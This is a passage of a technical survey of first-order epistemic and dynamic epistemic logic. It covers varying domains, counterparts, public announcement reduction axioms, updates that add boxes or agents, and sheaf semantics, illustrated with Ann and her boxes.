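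The choice of cover depends largely on context. A cover could include the function "the shortest spy", in which case anyone who believed that the shortest spy was a spy would believe of some particular person that he was a spy. Aloni relies on general principles of conversation to exclude such covers in ordinary cases. This seems right for the cards, where the purpose of the question makes the method of identification clear. In Ann's case, both sightings are equally relevant, so the theory explains why people might hesitate over the answer but doesn't determine what the answer is.

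### Roles and counterparts

Another remedy keeps names and variables rigid and adds roles. A role, such as "the box Ann lifted this morning", is a function from worlds to individuals that may be undefined at some worlds. Fitting's first-order intensional logic can express that a given individual plays a given role. Ann always knows that b is identical to itself, but she does not know whether the same box plays the roles "the box Ann lifted this morning" and "the box behind the window".

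On a simple version of this approach, Ann knows of b that it is heavy if b plays at least one role for her such that, at each of her alternatives, the box playing that role there is heavy. The role of being the box she lifted meets this condition, so she knows of b that it is heavy. She knows nothing of a box that plays no role for her, and the box in the cellar can be represented this way. Since a role can be unfilled, Ann can also wonder whether any box made the noise she heard behind the door.

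Corsi and Orlandelli instead give up the assumption that a variable stands for the same individual at every alternative. Its value can have several representatives, or counterparts, at an alternative. If Ann has seen two boxes at some alternative, both can represent b, since b is what she was actually looking at each time. When x and y both stand for b, x = y is true. But at that alternative x can stand for one box and y for the other, so Ann does not know of x and y that they are identical.

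Their semantics can also represent an example that Lauri Carlson took from a novel by Julian Symons. Arthur Brownjohn leads a double life as Major Mellon and deceives the police so successfully that they accuse him of murdering his alter ego. There is therefore someone who, as far as the police know, might be two people.

Corsi and Orlandelli prove that the two principles about identity correspond to conditions on representatives. Agents know all true identities if and only if no individual has more than one representative at the same world for the same agent. They know all true differences if and only if two individuals never share a representative. Agents can therefore also fail to know that two individuals are different. If Ann saw two different boxes but cannot rule out that they were the same, a single box at one of her alternatives represents both.

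The notation in Corsi and Tassi's *A New Approach to Epistemic Logic* (2013) makes clear what Ann fails to know. Their knowledge operator lists the things that the knowledge is about. If the list contains the box once, the formula means that Ann knows of it that it is identical to itself. This is always true, because each representative is identical to itself. If the list contains the box twice, the two entries can have different representatives, so the corresponding formula can be false.

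At the world with two boxes, the one in the back room is light. Since what Ann knows of b must be true of all its representatives, she does not know of b that it is heavy. With roles, she does know this, because a single suitable role is enough. Corsi and Orlandelli note a similar contrast with David Kaplan, who in their terms requires only one representative. Their stricter condition fits Ann's behaviour if she has to decide whether to bring a trolley to the back room. The more lenient one fits how she found out that b was heavy, which was by lifting it. Both are reasonable things to ask about, so Aloni's covers have the advantage of allowing either answer.

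Counterparts can also represent open existence. BF is valid if and only if everything that exists at an alternative represents something that actually exists, so it fails if an alternative contains a fourth box that represents nothing. But the semantics gives up the seemingly harmless principle that if there is something an agent knows to be φ, she knows that something is φ. This principle fails when the thing has no existing representative at one of her alternatives. Missing representatives also make unawareness a problem. If a box has no representatives at all, Ann trivially knows everything about it, so one would have to add a set of things she is aware of, as Board and Chung do.

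The table shows which of the three conditions each semantics can represent.

| Semantics | Open existence | Unawareness | Unrecognised identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant domain, rigid variables | no | no | no |
| Varying domains, rigid variables | yes | no | no |
| Regular domains for each agent | only for what other agents consider | in part | no |
| Awareness of objects | if domains vary | yes | no |
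| Non-rigid names | if domains vary | no | only between names |
| Conceptual covers | no | no | yes |
| Roles | if domains vary | yes, for things that play no role | yes |
| Counterparts | yes | no | yes |

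## Learning by ruling out possibilities

Ann could settle her doubt about a fourth box by asking the owner of the building. A true answer that she trusts would eliminate some of her alternatives and leave the others unchanged. Logicians first worked out this account of learning for logics without quantifiers. It extends to quantifiers with one extra axiom, which holds whether domains are constant or varying. But nearly all published systems have used constant domains, and Ann could not have had this doubt in those systems.

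### Public announcements

A public announcement is a true statement that all the agents hear and trust, and it is common knowledge among them that they do. It removes every world where the announced sentence is false. In the card game, Bob's statement that he does not have the white card removes the two deals in which he has it. Ann then considers only one deal possible, while Carol, who holds the white card, still considers two possible.

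Public announcement logic adds formulas of the form [φ!]ψ, which mean that if φ is true, then ψ is true after the announcement of φ. Let M be a model and g an assignment. M|φ is the model that remains when one deletes the worlds where φ is false under g. The remaining worlds keep their domains, the extensions of their predicates and the accessibility links among them. The truth clause is this:

[φ!]ψ is true at w in M under g if and only if φ is false at w in M under g, or ψ is true at w in M|φ under g.

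If φ is false, nobody can truthfully announce it, and [φ!]ψ is true whatever ψ may be.

In a quantified language, φ can have free variables, so which worlds survive may depend on the assignment g. Cohen, Tang and Wang (2021) therefore include the assignment in their notation for the updated model in *De Re Updates*. With varying domains, if d exists at only one world and an announcement deletes that world, d no longer belongs to the domain of any remaining world, but x may still stand for it. Assignments should therefore keep taking their values from the outer domain of the original model.

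### The reduction axioms

Each reduction axiom states that the formula on the left is equivalent to the one on the right.

| After the announcement | Before the announcement |
|---|---|
| [φ!]P(x) | φ → P(x) |
| [φ!]¬ψ | φ → ¬[φ!]ψ |
| [φ!](ψ ∧ χ) | [φ!]ψ ∧ [φ!]χ |
| [φ!]Kψ | φ → K[φ!]ψ |
| [φ!]∀xψ | φ → ∀x[φ!]ψ, if x is not free in φ |
| [φ!][χ!]ψ | [(φ ∧ [φ!]χ)!]ψ |

Without the row for ∀, these are the usual axioms of propositional public announcement logic. *Going Deep Inside Public Announcement Logic* (2026) presents the single-agent version as S5 plus reduction axioms.

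The first row applies only to atomic formulas, because an announcement does not change the facts at a world but can change what an agent knows there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Technical details of Public Announcement Logic* shows the error that results from replacing P(x) with Kq and announcing q. The row would then make [q!]Kq equivalent to q → Kq, so an agent could know q after hearing it only if she already knew it. The row for K gives the correct condition, q → K[q!]q, which is always true.

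To prove the axiom for ∀, suppose first that φ is false at w under g. Then both sides are true. Now suppose that φ is true at w under g, so w remains in the updated model.

1. The left side is true if and only if ψ is true at w in M|φ under every assignment that gives x a value in the domain of w and otherwise agrees with g. Since w has kept its domain, D(w) is the same set in M|φ as in M.
2. The right side is true if and only if [φ!]ψ is true at w in M under each of those same assignments.
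3. Since x is not free in φ, changing its value makes no difference to the worlds at which φ is true. Each of these assignments therefore leads to the same model, M|φ, and φ is true at w under all of them.
4. So the right side also requires exactly that ψ be true at w in M|φ under each of these assignments.

The proof mentions the domain of w and no other domain, so it does not matter whether other worlds have the same one.

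The axiom looks like BF and CBF combined, with [φ!] in place of K. Kishida's *Categories for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2017) treats [φ!] as an ordinary modal operator whose accessibility relation links each surviving world to its copy in the updated model. The copy has the same domain as the original, so domains neither grow nor shrink along this relation. Both principles therefore hold for announcements, even in models where neither holds for knowledge.

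The condition on x is necessary. Suppose boxes a and b are both blue, and Ann knows this of a but not of b. Let x stand for a. Then [Blue(x)!]∀xK Blue(x) is false, because announcing that a is blue teaches her nothing about b. But ∀x[Blue(x)!]K Blue(x) is true, because after either box is announced to be blue, she knows that that box is blue. Renaming the bound variable before applying the axiom avoids this problem.

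Applying the axioms repeatedly pushes an announcement inward until it reaches atomic formulas and disappears. For example:

- [φ!]K∀xRed(x) is equivalent to φ → K(φ → ∀xRed(x)).
- [φ!]∀xK Red(x) is equivalent to φ → ∀xK(φ → Red(x)).

So after hearing φ, Ann knows whatever she already knew to hold if φ is true. Since every formula with announcements is equivalent to one without, adding the reduction axioms to a complete system for quantified knowledge yields a complete system for announcements too. This works for both varying and constant domains, provided that every formula is either true or false at every world. The announcement operator is still convenient because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminating it can make formulas exponentially longer, even for S5 agents.

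### Hearing of a box and seeing it

Suppose Ann's model now has a third world, t, where the fourth box is e instead of d. She cannot tell any of the three worlds apart.

| | World u | World v | World t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | a, b, c | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, e |
| Red applies to | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Blue applies to | nothing | d | e |

Suppose that v is actual and the owner announces, "There is a fourth box." Formally, this means that there are at least four different things, which is true at v and t but false at u, so it rules out u. Every remaining alternative contains four boxes, one of them blue. Ann therefore knows that there is a fourth box and that some box is blue. But d does not exist at t, so she does not know of d that it exists or that it is blue. Since no other box is blue at v, her new knowledge is only de dicto.

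However many further sentences of the same kind the owner announces, he cannot rule out one of v and t without the other. Exchanging d with e and v with t leaves the model unchanged, so any sentence that contains only "red", "blue", identity, K, quantifiers and connectives has the same truth value at v as at t. To separate them, he has to refer to one of the boxes.

Suppose he takes Ann to the cellar and shows her d. We can represent this as the announcement of E(x), with x standing for d. This announcement eliminates world t, because d does not exist there, and leaves v as the only alternative. Ann now knows of d that it exists and that it is blue. All truth values in the table are for v.

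| Formula | At first | After "There is a fourth box" | After she sees d |
|---|---|---|---|
| K(there are at least four boxes) | false | true | true |
| K∃xBlue(x) | false | true | true |
| ∃xK Blue(x) | false | false | true |
| ∀xKE(x) | false | false | true |

Representing a demonstration in this way assumes that Ann can tell the box she sees from the one she would have seen at t. If "That" is a non-rigid name for whichever box the owner points to, it picks out d at v and e at t. Announcing "That is blue" then removes neither world. To have the effect of showing her d, the update must begin with the assignment: [x := That][Blue(x)!]. This is how Cohen and colleagues distinguish de re from de dicto updates. In their example, an agent knows that a name, a, picks out something with property P, but not which of two objects that is. The update [x := a][P(x)!] tells the agent, of that object,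 that it has P.

The difference also affects what Ann can foresee. If an ordinary announcement of φ would make her know ψ, then she knows in advance that ψ will be true if someone truthfully announces φ. Cohen and colleagues call this principle "no miracles" and point out that it fails for announcements of what a name picks out. Suppose Ann has heard that there is a fourth box but has not seen it, and let y stand for d. After the owner points at d, she knows that y is blue. She did not know beforehand that y would be blue after his gesture, because at t he would have pointed at e, and d would not have existed. The announcement of Blue(x) obeys the principle once x has a value. The principle fails here because the assignment gives x different values at v and t.

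Ann also learns more than she should from seeing d. Only v is left, so she knows that there are exactly four boxes, since no world in the model contains both d and e. Adding a fourth world with all five boxes corrects this. After she saw d, v and the new world would both remain possible, and she would be unsure whether e also existed.

Now return to the three-world model and suppose that u is actual. Ann has inspected all the boxes and found them red, but she does not know that every box is red. The owner says, "These are all the boxes," pointing to a, b and c. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for those boxes, he has announced this:

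∀y(y = x₁ ∨ y = x₂ ∨ y = x₃)

This is false at v and t, so only u remains, and Ann knows that every box is red. She already knew from her inspections that every box was red if there were no others. Now she also knows that there are no others, so the inference from each box to all boxes succeeds. The same inference succeeds for any other property. Whatever else Ann may be unsure about, none of her remaining alternatives contains a box that u lacks, and this is enough for BF to hold at u for every formula φ. Announcing "There are exactly three boxes" would have had the same effect, because she already knew of a, b and c that they existed.

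Similarly, CBF fails at v as long as Ann does not know of d that it exists, and it holds once she has seen d.

### The same steps with a constant domain

In a constant-domain version of the first step, every world has the domain a, b, c, d, e, and the existence predicate E applies at each world to the boxes in the upper table. Any agent in a constant-domain model already knows how many things there are, so announcing "There are at least four things" to Ann removes no world.

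The owner's announcement therefore has to concern the boxes that exist:

∃x₁∃x₂∃x₃∃x₄(E(x₁) ∧ E(x₂) ∧ E(x₃) ∧ E(x₄) ∧ the four are all different)

This is false at u and true at v and t, so it removes the same world as before. Ann then knows that a blue box exists, K∃x(E(x) ∧ Blue(x)), but there is no existing box that she knows to be blue. In general, a sentence and its relativised form are true at corresponding worlds, so announcing them deletes corresponding worlds, and the two models still match afterwards. One can therefore relativise [φ!]ψ by relativising φ and ψ separately.

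The models differ over unrestricted sentences. After the announcement, the following is true at v in the constant-domain model:

∃x∃yK(E(x) ↔ ¬E(y))

The sentence means that there are two things of which Ann knows that exactly one exists. With constant domains it is true at v, and the two things are d and e. With varying domains it is false at v, because e is not in the range of the outer quantifiers. The constant-domain description would be right if Ann had a delivery note that listed d and e as the only candidates. If she has only heard that there is a fourth box, the description is wrong, because she has no information that narrows the candidates to d and e. The problem remains after she sees d. In the constant-domain model she then knows that there is something that does not exist, namely e, whereas in the varying-domain model no remaining world contains e.

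### Domains in published systems

In *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic*, Kooi (2008) aimed to take a first step towards a dynamic epistemic logic with predicates and quantifiers. The individuals in Kooi's models are the agents, so the language can express that everyone knows something, or that the worst student knows it. All worlds have the same set of agents, the analogue of BF is valid, and updates leave the set of agents unchanged.

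The updates use event models, which list the events that might be taking place, the condition under which each can occur, and which events an agent cannot tell apart. Each world of the updated model is a pair of an old world and an event that can occur there. A public announcement is the special case with a single event.

Kooi's example is a professor who keeps changing his mind about which colleagues are his friends. On the day before his birthday, he sends his friends a message saying whether the party will be at the pub or at his house, and sends his enemies nothing. Everyone knows that he does this every year, so each colleague can tell whether he is a friend by whether he gets a message. The friends end up with common knowledge of where the party is, although it is not common knowledge among them who the friends are. The colleagues can learn where the party is or which of them belong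 to a known group, but not that the professor has a colleague they had not heard of. Kooi suggests varying domains as a way to study questions of existence.

The validity problem for Kooi's logic is Π¹₁-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding the truth of any arithmetical statement that begins with "for every set of numbers". No system with finite proofs can therefore prove all the valid formulas. The difficulty comes from an operator for repeating a step any number of times, not from the fixed set of agents. Kooi takes this operator from a logic of computer programs that has the same difficulty, and uses it to define common knowledge.

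*Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* leaves out this operator and has a complete set of axioms. They include BF for knowledge and a reduction axiom for ∀ of the form discussed above, called "Dynamic Barcan". Actions can change both facts and knowledge, but they "do not introduce or remove" agents or objects, so each updated model keeps the same domain.

Even with a fixed domain, the difference between de dicto and de re knowledge can affect what an agent has to do. In one of the planning problems, a monitor reports that a machine is malfunctioning, and an administrator must restart it by entering its serial number. The goal is for somebody to know that every machine is working. One administrator knows which serial number belongs to which machine and can reach the goal with one restart. The other knows both numbers but not which machine each belongs to, so she must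 restart both.

Ma extended public announcement logic to the first order in 2011. In a talk abstract on the *LIRa session* seminar page (2012) of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, Kohei Kishida describes Ma's work as a brief first attempt with constant domains, although Kooi's paper is older than Ma's. Kishida wanted a more flexible way to model how an ontology can evolve as agents learn. In *Categories for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, each world has its own domain, and worlds that survive an update keep their domains.

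However, every individual at a world must have exactly one counterpart at each accessible world, so these domains do not vary freely. The resulting logic is ordinary quantifier logic plus the chosen modal logic, so with S5 it includes both classical laws that Prior needed to derive BF. The counterpart requirement excludes Ann's model, because d would need a counterpart at u different from those of a, b and c.

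Cohen and colleagues also use a constant domain and leave varying domains to future work. Their language has no quantifiers, only assignments such as [x := a], which make some updates easier to express. If a password could be any natural number, announcing it in ordinary sentences would take a different sentence for each number. In their system, [x := a][(x = a)!] covers every case. They use event models to describe a situation where one agent learns Cindy's password while another, who is present, cannot tell whether it is Cindy's or Dave's.

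Without an existence predicate, none of these systems can represent an S5 agent who is unsure whether there is a fourth individual. The quantifier axiom does not require constant domains, since its proof works equally well for varying ones. The other reduction axioms do not mention domains.

### Knowledge that lasts

Suppose ψ is a non-epistemic formula, one that contains neither K nor an announcement. If Ann knows ψ, she still knows it after any announcement:

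Kψ → [φ!]Kψ

Whether ψ is true at a world depends only on that world's domain and the extensions of predicates there. An update changes neither at the worlds that survive, so if ψ was true at all of Ann's alternatives, it is true at all those that remain. This holds for general sentences such as "every box is red" and "there are exactly four boxes". It also holds for de re knowledge, so once Ann knows of d that it is blue, she continues to know it. The argument relies on domains staying the same, because an update that put a blue box into a surviving world would make "every box is red" false there.

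Epistemic sentences, by contrast, can become false when an agent learns something. An S5 agent who does not know whether there is a fourth box knows that she does not know it. When the owner tells her, she loses that knowledge because it is no longer true. Announcing some epistemic sentences even makes them false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the person addressed cannot know a sentence of the form "p is true and you do not know it", because knowing the first half would make the second half false.

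Ann's model shows that quantifiers can make a difference here. Suppose that v is actual, that x stands for d, and that Ann has not yet heard anything from the owner. Compare two announcements:

E(x) ∧ ¬KE(x)

∃x(E(x) ∧ ¬KE(x))

The first announcement is that d exists and Ann does not know that it does. This is true only at v, so u and t are eliminated. Ann then knows that d exists, which makes the announcement false. The second announcement is that there is a box Ann does not know to exist. This is false at u, but true at v because of d and at t because of e, so only u is eliminated. Since d is still absent from t and e from v, the announcement remains true at both worlds, and Ann knows that it is true. Without t, the second announcement would have been self-defeating too, because v would have been Ann's only remaining alternative.

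Knowledge lasts partly because announcements are always true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a method from Gerbrandy and Groeneveld (1997) that allows false ones. It keeps all the worlds and deletes only the accessibility links that lead to worlds where the announced sentence is false. Suppose v is actual and the owner wrongly says that there are only three boxes. Ann's only alternative is then u, and she falsely believes that there is no fourth box. If he corrects himself, the link to u is deleted too. Ann then has no alternatives left, so by the clause for K she believes everything, including contradictions. In a variant by Steiner (2006), agents ignore any announcement they believe to be false. Ann would then disregard the correction, and her beliefs would stay consistent.

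### Boxes that no world contains

Deleting worlds cannot add a new individual to the model. Suppose a box f exists at none of the three worlds. After any sequence of announcements, every remaining domain was in the model at the start, so f exists at none of Ann's alternatives. She therefore knows that f does not exist. This fact is non-epistemic, so no announcement can remove her knowledge of it.

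For the same reason, Ann knows from the beginning that there are at most four boxes. If a fifth is delivered, the model cannot represent the owner telling her so. "There are five boxes" is false at every world of the model, so announcing it would eliminate them all. To represent Ann learning that there are five boxes, the modeller must include a world with five boxes from the start, which means that Ann already considered a fifth box possible.

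This is not a drawback when Ann is already wondering whether there is a fourth box. The model then contains worlds with and without one, and the owner's answer rules out one kind or the other. But this approach poorly describes someone who finds a box without ever having considered that there might be another. To model her learning, we would have to build the question into the model in advance or use an update that changes the worlds' domains.

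## Updates that add individuals

If a van delivers a box that exists at none of Ann's alternatives, she cannot learn about it from an announcement, because announcements only remove worlds. The update has to change the domains. Its logic is almost as simple as that of announcements, but the modeller has to decide what the new box is like and who notices it. Ann may also lose knowledge of generalizations, which cannot happen with an announcement.

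### Adding a box to every domain

Suppose that Ann's building now contains only two boxes, a and b, both red. Let c be a box that belongs to no domain in the model M, and let the language have a rigid name for it, also written c. The update [+c] keeps the worlds, the accessibility relation and the properties of the old boxes, and puts c into the domain of every world. If M+c is the resulting model, the truth clause is this:

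[+c]ψ is true at w in M under g if and only if ψ is true at w in M+c under g.

The axiom for ∀ that lets the quantifier and an announcement change places does not hold for [+c], because [+c]∀xψ is not equivalent to ∀x[+c]ψ. Suppose c is blue. In ∀x[+c]Red(x), the quantifier ranges over the boxes that exist before the delivery. Both are still red afterwards, so the formula is true. In [+c]∀xRed(x), the quantifier also ranges over c, so the formula is false.

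Like an announcement, [+c] is a modal operator that links each world to its copy in the new model, but the copy has an extra individual. Since the domain grows from a world to its copy, one direction of the equivalence, [+c]∀xψ → ∀x[+c]ψ (the analogue of CBF), is valid, but the converse (the analogue of BF) is not.

The correct axiom adds the missing case:

[+c]∀xψ ↔ (∀x[+c]ψ ∧ [+c]ψ(c))

The proof is short.

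1. The left side is true at w in M if and only if ψ is true at w in M+c for every value of x in D(w), and also when x stands for c.
2. The condition on members of D(w) is what ∀x[+c]ψ expresses, because its quantifier picks a value for x before the update and x keeps that value afterwards.
3. The condition on c is what [+c]ψ(c) expresses. Since the name c is rigid, it can replace x even inside the scope of K.

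The proof uses only the domain of w, so the axiom holds whether domains are constant or varying. The version for ∃ has "or" in place of "and", so something is φ after the delivery if and only if c or one of the old boxes is φ after the delivery.

### What the modeller has to supply

Applying the axioms repeatedly pushes [+c] inward until it reaches atomic formulas. If x is an old box, [+c]Red(x) is equivalent to Red(x). But M does not determine whether c will be red, so the modeller has to specify this for every world. One way is to choose a sentence ρ about the old model that is true at exactly the worlds where c is to be red.

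| After c arrives | Before c arrives |
|---|---|
| [+c]Red(x) | Red(x) |
| [+c]Red(c) | ρ |
| [+c]E(c) | always true |
| [+c](x = c) | always false |
| [+c]¬ψ | ¬[+c]ψ |
| [+c](ψ ∧ χ) | [+c]ψ ∧ [+c]χ |
| [+c]Kψ | K[+c]ψ |
| [+c]∀xψ | ∀x[+c]ψ ∧ [+c]ψ(c) |

The rows with a free variable x are correct because, before the update, x can only stand for an old individual. Every other predicate needs a condition like ρ, and a two-place predicate such as "heavier than" needs one that specifies how c compares with each old box. Once the modeller has supplied these conditions, the axioms can be used to eliminate [+c] from every formula, just as reduction axioms are used to eliminate announcement operators. The result can be much longer than the original, since each quantifier leaves two copies of the formula in its scope, and n nested quantifiers can leave 2ⁿ copies.

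The choice of ρ affects what Ann knows. By the table, she knows that c is red after the delivery if and only if she knew ρ before it. If she had just one alternative, c has one colour there, so she knows its colour without having seen it. To leave her unsure, the modeller can use an event model with two events that she cannot tell apart, the delivery of a red c and the delivery of a blue c. The new model then contains a copy of the old world for each event:

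| | Red delivery | Blue delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Red applies to | a, b, c | a, b |
| Blue applies to | nothing | c |

In this model everyone notices the delivery, so c's existence immediately becomes common knowledge. Suppose instead that Bob signs for the box while Ann is out. The event model then needs a third event, in which no box arrives. If Ann knows that a van may have come, she cannot tell any of the three events apart. She remains an S5 agent, but c is missing from one of her alternatives, so the update turns a constant domain into a varying one. If the possibility of a van has not occurred to her, her only alternative is the one where no box arrived, and she falsely believes that there are only two boxes.

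### Losing universal knowledge

Before the delivery, Ann has searched the building and knows that every box is red. Suppose that the van then brings a red box and she hears it arrive but does not see it. "Every box is red" is still true, but it is false at her other alternative, so K∀xRed(x) has become false. If the box is blue, the sentence itself has become false and nobody can know it. For the simple update [+c], the axioms give the exact condition for keeping the knowledge:

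[+c]K∀xRed(x) ↔ (K∀xRed(x) ∧ Kρ)

She must have known in advance that c would be red. Whatever colour c is, she no longer knows that there are exactly two boxes, but she still knows that some box is red.

One explanation of the loss is that Ann never knew that every box was red. Knowing it requires ruling out boxes of other colours, and she had not done so if a blue one could turn up. This explanation is right if c was in the cellar all along, because Ann had not looked there. In that case, a model whose only boxes are a and b misdescribed her from the start, and applying [+c] corrects the modeller's mistake rather than representing a change in the building. A better model would include c at some of Ann's alternatives, and her discovery would eliminate the others.

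The other explanation is that "every box" has changed its range. Suppose Ann searched the whole building at eleven and the van came at noon. At eleven, "every box in the building is red" was a claim about two boxes, and she had seen both. At one o'clock the same words make a claim about three. Nothing she knew about the first two boxes has been lost, as the axioms confirm:

[+c]K∀x(x ≠ c → Red(x)) ↔ K∀xRed(x)

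After the delivery, Ann knows that every box other than c is red if and only if she knew beforehand that every box was red. The axiom for ∀ splits the formula into the claim that every old box is red and a claim about c, which is trivially true because c = c.

This second explanation is better for deliveries. If a possible delivery at noon could prevent Ann from knowing at eleven what was then in the building, hardly anyone would know a general truth about a collection that can grow. But the explanation assumes that "every box" covered only the boxes present at the time. If the owner had told her that every box the company would ever stock was red, a blue delivery would show that he was wrong and that she had not known it. For that claim, the domain should include future boxes from the start, with a predicate for those that have arrived. An update that adds individuals is suitable only when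 the quantifier ranges over only what is present at the time.

### Agents who arrive and leave

When an update adds an agent rather than a box, the modeller must also specify what the new agent believes. *Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani 2022) extends event models so that events can add and remove agents. In its logic of belief, Bᵢφ means that agent i believes φ, and Pᵢφ means that φ is true at one or more of i's alternatives. Accessibility is transitive but need not be reflexive or Euclidean. The language has no quantifiers, so the axiom for ∀ does not apply.

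There is no separate domain of existing agents either. An agent i exists at a world if it has an alternative there, which is expressed by Pᵢ⊤, where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. Singh and colleagues note that Wang, Wei and Seligman had the same idea independently. This encoding makes belief in another agent's existence easy to express, since BⱼPᵢ⊤ means that j believes i exists. But a box has no alternatives, so it can never exist in this sense. An agent whose beliefs have become contradictory has no alternatives either. Ann's beliefs became contradictory after the owner corrected his false announcement, so on this encoding she would have ceased to exist.

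An agent-update frame is an event model whose events can also change basic facts. Arrows between events show how each agent is affected:

- An observation arrow from u to v means that when u happens, the agent thinks v may be happening.
- An addition arrow from u to v means that u adds the agent, who then considers the outcome of v possible.
- A deletion arrow from u to v cancels the agent's observation arrow between them.

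The sum-product update applies such a frame to a model. As with other event models, the new worlds are pairs (s, u) of an old world s and an event u. An agent's alternatives at (s, u) come from three sources.

| Source | Alternative | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unforgotten | (t, v) | t was an alternative to s for the agent, who has an observation arrow from u to v that no deletion arrow cancels |
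| Ascribed | (s, v) | the agent has an addition arrow from u to v |
| Inherited | (t, u) | t was an alternative to s for an observer of u |

An observer of u is an agent who, when u happens, thinks that only u is happening. Only an agent that u adds and does not also delete can have ascribed or inherited alternatives. A final step makes the agent's relation transitive by adding a direct link wherever there is a chain of links.

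### The warden, Tom and the gruffalo

In Singh and colleagues' first example, a warden arrives at a dormitory. The security guard believes p and the residents do not. Everyone sees the arrival, so the warden inherits the alternatives of both the guard and the residents. An agent with more alternatives believes less, so the warden believes only what the guard and the residents all believe, and has no belief about p.

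Inheritance is a reasonable default for a newcomer about whom nobody knows much, such as a new member of a WhatsApp group. But it also affects agents who already have beliefs. In a variant without the guard, a warden who believes p meets residents who do not, and afterwards considers both p and ¬p possible. An introduction should not by itself make someone give up a belief. The warden also loses negative introspection, because p is now possible for the warden, but the warden does not believe that p is possible. The warden's beliefs do not pass to the residents, and Singh and colleagues need this asymmetry to model lies.

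When a student, Tom, joins one hall of the dormitory, only the residents of that hall, the warden and the guard see him arrive. The frame has one event that adds Tom and another in which nothing happens, and the residents of other halls think the second is occurring. Tom inherits alternatives from those who saw him. The others' beliefs stay the same, so they do not come to believe that he exists. Departures work the same way. If John leaves and only his own hall notices, the residents of other halls continue to believe that he lives there.

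The longest example is Julia Donaldson's children's book *The Gruffalo*. A mouse scares off a fox by inventing a monster, the gruffalo, that eats foxes. In the event as the mouse sees it, nobody arrives, but in the event as the fox sees it, the update adds a gruffalo. With m, f, o and g for the mouse, fox, owl and gruffalo, the following is then true:

¬P_g⊤ ∧ P_fP_g⊤ ∧ B_mB_fP_g⊤ ∧ ¬P_oP_g⊤

There is no gruffalo, but the fox considers one possible, and the mouse believes that the fox believes in it. The owl was not listening and does not consider a gruffalo possible. The gruffalo's wish to eat the fox is an ascribed belief, since no observer could have passed it on. The mouse never said whether the gruffalo also believes that grass is green, so inheritance determines the answer.

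The mouse plays the same trick on the owl, and neither victim knows about the other. Then a real gruffalo appears. A private update represents this by changing the mouse's beliefs but not the fox's or the owl's. The mouse boasts that everyone fears it and takes the gruffalo to meet the fox and the owl. They run away from the gruffalo, but the gruffalo thinks they are running from the mouse and flees too. The language cannot distinguish appearance from reality, so the model represents part of the gruffalo's reasoning with basic facts that stand for implications, such as "if the mouse threatens the owl, it threatens the gruffalo".

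The same mechanism models real and imaginary arrivals. They differ only in which worlds' domains gain the new individual, just as Bob's unnoticed delivery added c to some domains and not others.

### Axioms and complexity for changing agents

For agents that an event does not add, the reduction axiom is the usual one for event models, except that it ignores deleted arrows. For an agent a that event u adds, the axiom states that a considers φ possible after u if and only if u can happen and at least one of these conditions holds:

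- a already considered it possible that φ would be true after some event that a observes.
- φ would be true after an event to which a has an addition arrow from u.
- Some observer of u considers it possible that φ would be true after u.

The second condition contains no belief operator for a, and the third uses another agent's. Both correspond to [+c]ψ(c) in the axiom for boxes, because the update has to supply what the old model does not contain.

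Singh and colleagues state that their axioms are sound and complete for transitive models. As printed, however, the axiom for newcomers covers only single links, whereas the update also adds links for chains. Suppose p is true only at world t′. At s, the guard's only alternative is t and a resident's only alternative is s itself. At t, the resident's only alternative is t′. A new warden who inherits links from both can get from s to t and from t to t′, so the update makes t′ one of the warden's alternatives at s. The warden therefore considers p possible at s. But the axiom implies that the warden does not, because neither the guard nor the resident considers p possible at s. The problem does not arise if the warden inherits links from only one observer, whose relation is already transitive. With several observers, either the axiom or the update needs to change.

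The paper also gives bounds for checking whether a formula is true in a given model and for deciding whether it is satisfiable. "Choice" means that the language can describe an update as one of several alternatives.

| Problem | Without choice | With choice |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in a given model | polynomial time | polynomial space |
| Satisfiability | polynomial space | nondeterministic exponential time |

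If these bounds are right, adding and removing agents makes neither problem harder than it is for ordinary event models. The satisfiability results rely on the reduction axioms, so they depend on those axioms being repaired. The polynomial-time bound is also doubtful. The paper cites a proof by de Haan and van de Pol that, for ordinary updates over equivalence relations, checking truth without choice is already as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial space. Equivalence relations are transitive and ordinary updates are a special case of the new ones, so both results can hold only if every problem solvable in polynomial space is also solvable in polynomial time, which few theorists expect.

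### Sheaves and a changing ontology

According to the ILLC abstract, Kishida's semantics for first-order announcements was meant to let both the vocabulary and the ontology evolve. *Generalized Topological Semantics for First-Order Modal Logic* (Kishida 2010) gives two reasons why this should involve sheaves. The first is that a logic of knowledge should keep all the classical laws of quantification, which Kripke's varying-domain semantics does not do. The second is that it should allow people to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, even if this is a necessary truth.

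In a sheaf, each individual lives at exactly one world, and a "residence map" assigns it to that world. The individuals assigned to w form its domain, D(w). Each individual must have exactly one counterpart at every accessible world, so whenever wRv, a function takes each member of D(w) to its counterpart in D(v). D(v) can also contain new individuals, which are not counterparts of anything in D(w). The function can give two members of D(w) the same counterpart. If worlds are stages of inquiry, this could represent astronomers discovering that what they took to be two stars is a single planet.

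No individual can have two counterparts at one world, so Ann cannot wonder whether the single box she saw in two rooms was two boxes. In *Topological Completeness of First-Order Modal Logic*, Awodey and Kishida describe the resulting logic when K obeys S4 and prove it complete for a topological version of the semantics, in which Kφ is true at a world if φ holds throughout some open set around it. In this logic, CBF and x = y → K(x = y) are theorems, but BF and x ≠ y → K(x ≠ y) are not. With S5, the last two are also provable, so an S5 agent's alternatives can neither gain individuals nor merge them.

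The ontology can thus differ between a world and one accessible from it, but an update does not change the ontology of any world, so the axiom for ∀ still has no extra case. In *Categories for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Kishida remarks that this axiom may be too strong for some purposes, which would require a more flexible update. Sheaves allow such an update, since one could add a c to every domain and make each c the counterpart of the others. Every individual would still have exactly one counterpart at each accessible world, and the axiom for ∀ would take the longer form derived for [+c].

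### Becoming aware

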